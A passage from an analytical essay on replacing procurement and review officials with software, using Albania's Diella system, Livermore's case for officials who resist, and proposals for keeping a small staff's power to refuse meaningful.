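SPAK also placed the director and deputy director of the agency that designed Diella under house arrest. The investigation covers alleged tender rigging and the alleged kidnapping of a businessman to make him withdraw a bid. When El País described both cases in February 2026, the accusations had not been tested at trial.

If the allegations about the agency are true, they show a weakness in the plan. Someone who controls a system's rules or data can favour a bidder without bribing anyone who evaluates bids. For example, a specification might demand ten years' experience with a product that only one company sells. Software that applied this requirement neutrally would still pick that company every time. Rama also wants to use Diella to supervise specifications, which might catch such tricks, but someone would still have to oversee the system itself.

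### Livermore's case for officials who resist

In December 2025, Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, used Albania as the starting point for a more general argument in *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, published in The Regulatory Review. He accepts that better design could fix many of the faults people usually complain about in government algorithms, such as bias and opacity, but his objection would apply even to an algorithm with none of them.

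Livermore begins with how liberal governments restrain themselves. Their officials argue with each other, talk back to superiors and delay decisions they oppose. In his view, even elected leaders in a liberal democracy should meet resistance from the institutions they run, because it protects the public against hasty or tyrannical uses of power. Under the usual theory of delegation, such resistance is a failure, because an agent should faithfully do what the principal wants.

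Software that carries out instructions offers no such resistance. Nobody inside it can be persuaded to delay an order, and changing what it does means rewriting it. If a government replaces enough officials with software, its orders take effect without passing anyone who might object. Livermore calls this "algoarchy" and reserves "algocracy" for systems in which algorithms support institutions that people still run.

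Keeping a person in the loop doesn't satisfy him either. He imagines isolated workers in cubicles clicking "approve", which would make human control a formality. An official in a working institution can ask a colleague whether an order looks odd or take an objection to a superior, but a worker who sees one item at a time can do neither, and may not know enough to suspect a problem.

As an invented example, suppose an order has to pass three officials, each with a 20% chance of refusing an improper one. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. If they fear for their jobs and each official's chance of refusing falls to 2%, the combined chance falls to 6%. If software does all three jobs, the chance is zero unless somebody has written a rule against that kind of order.

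Resistance also blocks proper orders. If each of the three officials independently blocks 5% of proper orders by mistake, about 14% of proper orders will be blocked. Livermore's essay treats resistance as valuable on the whole but offers no evidence on how often officials use it well.

Corruption adds to the drawbacks of letting officials refuse, because an official who can block a contract can demand a bribe to let it through. This is probably why Livermore concedes that relying more on algorithms may be defensible in Albanian procurement. The country has a recognised corruption problem, and matching bids to requirements seems at first to be a technical task.

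He qualifies the concession by arguing that, although an official who steers a contract to a relative is corrupt, contracts that go to an emerging community can help bring it into political life. He adds that local officials can use contracts to build alliances that challenge the governing coalition, and that a system designed to stop favouritism may stop this too. This qualification is the weakest part of the essay. From outside, a contract for an emerging community can look identical to one for a political client, and a losing bidder has reason to resent both. A government that wants to help such communities could write the preference into law, where everyone can see it.

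Livermore's claim that an algorithm always carries out its orders is also too broad. In neighbouring Kosovo, the procurement system checks whether the budget contains the money for a purchase and reserves it once the tender opens. The chair of the procurement regulator attributes a 30–35% fall in signed contracts in the first nine months of 2026 to this link with the budget, according to Albeu's *Kosovo prepares to modernize public procurement as signed contracts fall* (2026). He doesn't rule out other causes, and a fall in the number of contracts doesn't necessarily mean they are better. Still, software of this kind can block the officials who use it, though it constrains the government as a whole only if the government can't quietly change the rule.

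### When officials are present but nobody objects

Checks can also disappear while every institution and official stays in place. *Frictionless Government and Foreign Relations* (Deeks and Eichensehr, 2024) examines periods when both parties, both houses of Congress and the President overwhelmingly agree on a policy. This tends to happen in American foreign relations after an attack or during a conflict.

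In such periods Congress stops checking the President and the opposition party stops criticising him. Government agencies also argue less, both internally and with each other, which leaves officials more prone to groupthink and to favouring evidence that confirms their views. Courts seldom make up for this lost scrutiny. Justice Jackson, who had wanted someone outside the investigation to judge search warrants, wrote in 1952 that a president's authority is "at its maximum" when he acts with Congress's authorisation. A court will then stop him only if the federal government as a whole lacks the power to act.

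Deeks and Eichensehr's examples include the internment of Japanese Americans, the Vietnam War, and the renditions and torture that followed the attacks of September 11. Policies made this way have escalated conflicts, provoked adversaries into actions that damaged American security, and unlawfully targeted people at home whom the government linked to a foreign enemy. Opposition grew only after serious harm. Deeks and Eichensehr treat the American response to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine as a case of agreement without these problems so far.

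The article is about political consensus and does not discuss replacing officials with software, so extending it to automation is an inference. One important difference is that officials who agree today may later change their minds, as many did over Vietnam, but once the government automates a post, nobody is left in it who could do so. The remedies that Deeks and Eichensehr propose would also fare differently under automation.

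Congress and the executive would impose some of these safeguards on themselves. They could require somebody to argue the opposing case, require written reasons, and set dates for revisiting a policy. A language model could produce the dissent and the reasons in seconds, so neither would prove that an official had doubted anything. A date on which a policy lapses unless renewed doesn't depend on who writes the paperwork, though the renewal could become a formality.

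Other remedies come from outside the agency, through lawsuits, lobbying, and slow implementation by companies or state governments. Lawsuits and lobbying remain possible even if the agency employs very few officials. Slow implementation requires people who still have something to implement, so automation threatens this remedy most directly.

### The case for automating procedure

A government that can't act in time may abolish its safeguards, and a faster procedure could remove the temptation. *Abundant Government*, an essay by an urban technology fellow at Cornell Tech, makes this case using the example of New York City's environmental review, which can easily take two years. Deregulation would be quicker but give up the protection. Statutory deadlines rarely come with more staff or fewer steps, so agencies miss them.

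The city's technical manual runs to 800 pages. According to the essay, it contains less expert judgement than expected and mostly describes routine work, such as compiling population data, multiplying traffic factors in a spreadsheet and exporting sixty variations of a building's shadow. A demonstration program did some of these analyses in seconds instead of weeks. The essay estimates that software could largely take over 75% of the city's methods, and perhaps 90%. People would still do most of the physical sampling, weigh the findings, hold public meetings and make the final decision.

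The 75% figure is one person's estimate of a share of methods, not of review time. Automating those methods would cut a two-year review to about six months if they also take up 75% of the time, but only to sixteen months if they take up a third. Even so, small developers who can't afford many consultants would benefit, and nobody would have to repeal a rule.

Whether a safeguard still works when it is done faster depends on what it contributes. A shadow study is useful for the information in it, so an accurate one done in a minute protects a playground as well as one done in a month. The same goes for most of the paperwork in a tender. Albania plans a virtual file for every business, drawn from more than forty public registers, so that bidders no longer have to collect certificates. This should attract more bidders, and it removes a chance for officials who issue certificates to ask for bribes.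 But a mistake in a register could exclude an honest company from every tender at once, so the company needs a quick way to correct it.

Software can evaluate bids overnight, but waiting periods still matter because a losing bidder needs time to read the decision and find any errors in it, much as a clinic needs weeks to gather evidence for a comment on a regulation. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that Rama said in November that, contrary to early statements about the plan, the process would not be "closed off on Diella's screen" and losers would be able to check every page by hand. Those checks will be of little use if the contract is signed before the losing bidders finish them.

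The argument for speed fails where a step is valuable because somebody can refuse. If an independent official has to approve a contract, replacing that official with software that approves it in a second gets the government its contract sooner but removes the only person who could have stopped it. *Abundant Government* avoids this by leaving the final approval or rejection to people. But it also advises governments to ask whether each step requires a person, and people doing routine work sometimes refuse too. A clerk who assembles tender files might notice that the same company always wins by one euro, and decline to pass the file on. Surden's term for this kind of check is a latent constraint. Because no statute gave the clerk that role, a government that automates her job may not realise that it has removed a check.

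Even the official who makes the final decision may stop using her own judgement. Spatola (2026) reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that AI systems that gave direct answers made people more reliant on them over time, and worse at noticing even obvious errors when the answers later turned out wrong. Utah's judges approved warrants within minutes without any such system, so an official given a ready-made recommendation could easily be quicker.

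### Keeping refusal real with a small staff

If software does the routine work, a procurement office might keep only a handful of people. Four powers would help them exercise their formal right to refuse.

| Power | What happens without it | Position in Albania |
|---|---|---|
| Separate appointment | The government picks people who will agree | The Prime Minister is responsible for Diella |
| Access to the record | The official sees a recommendation but not the bids behind it | Rama promises that anyone with concerns can check by hand |
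| Protection from dismissal | Refusing can end a career | Not among the court's reported conditions for using AI |
| Authority to suspend a decision | The official can object but the contract goes ahead | The court wants the system itself to be suspendable if its data may be compromised |

Each power depends on the others. An official who can suspend contracts but can't see the bids would have to guess which contracts to suspend. And a minister who can dismiss the official can remove her instead of overruling her.

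As Radio Nacional reports it, the Albanian court's condition on suspension concerns manipulated or compromised data, so it wouldn't obviously cover a system that worked as designed and favoured a minister's friends. It is also unclear from the reports who would order the suspension. If it were the Prime Minister, who runs the system, the safeguard would fail when he had something to hide. The Balluku case came closer to a real refusal, since prosecutors sought her suspension against the Prime Minister's wishes and he could not undo it.

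Time limits what a few people can do with these powers. Suppose three officials each work 220 eight-hour days a year, a total of 5,280 hours, and the country runs 5,000 tenders. If they must approve every tender, they have about an hour for each, and their approval will probably become a formality. If they instead examine 250 tenders chosen at random and 150 that draw a credible complaint, they have about 13 hours for each. They would give up their signature on the other 4,600 and have to rely on the threat of suspension to protect those. To check that the officials were still paying attention, an auditor could follow Spatola's advice to test people after long exposure to a system, for instance by planting faulty recommendations.

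An official with all four powers could also take larger bribes, since so much would depend on her, and protection from dismissal would make her harder to remove. Requiring two officials to agree on a suspension would make suspensions harder to sell, but it would also let one corrupt official block the other's honest objection. It might be better to let either official suspend a contract for, say, ten days, with published reasons, and leave any longer suspension to a court. A company that bribed an official could then delay a rival's contract by only ten days, and an honest official could still stop a bad contract long enough for a judge to look at it.
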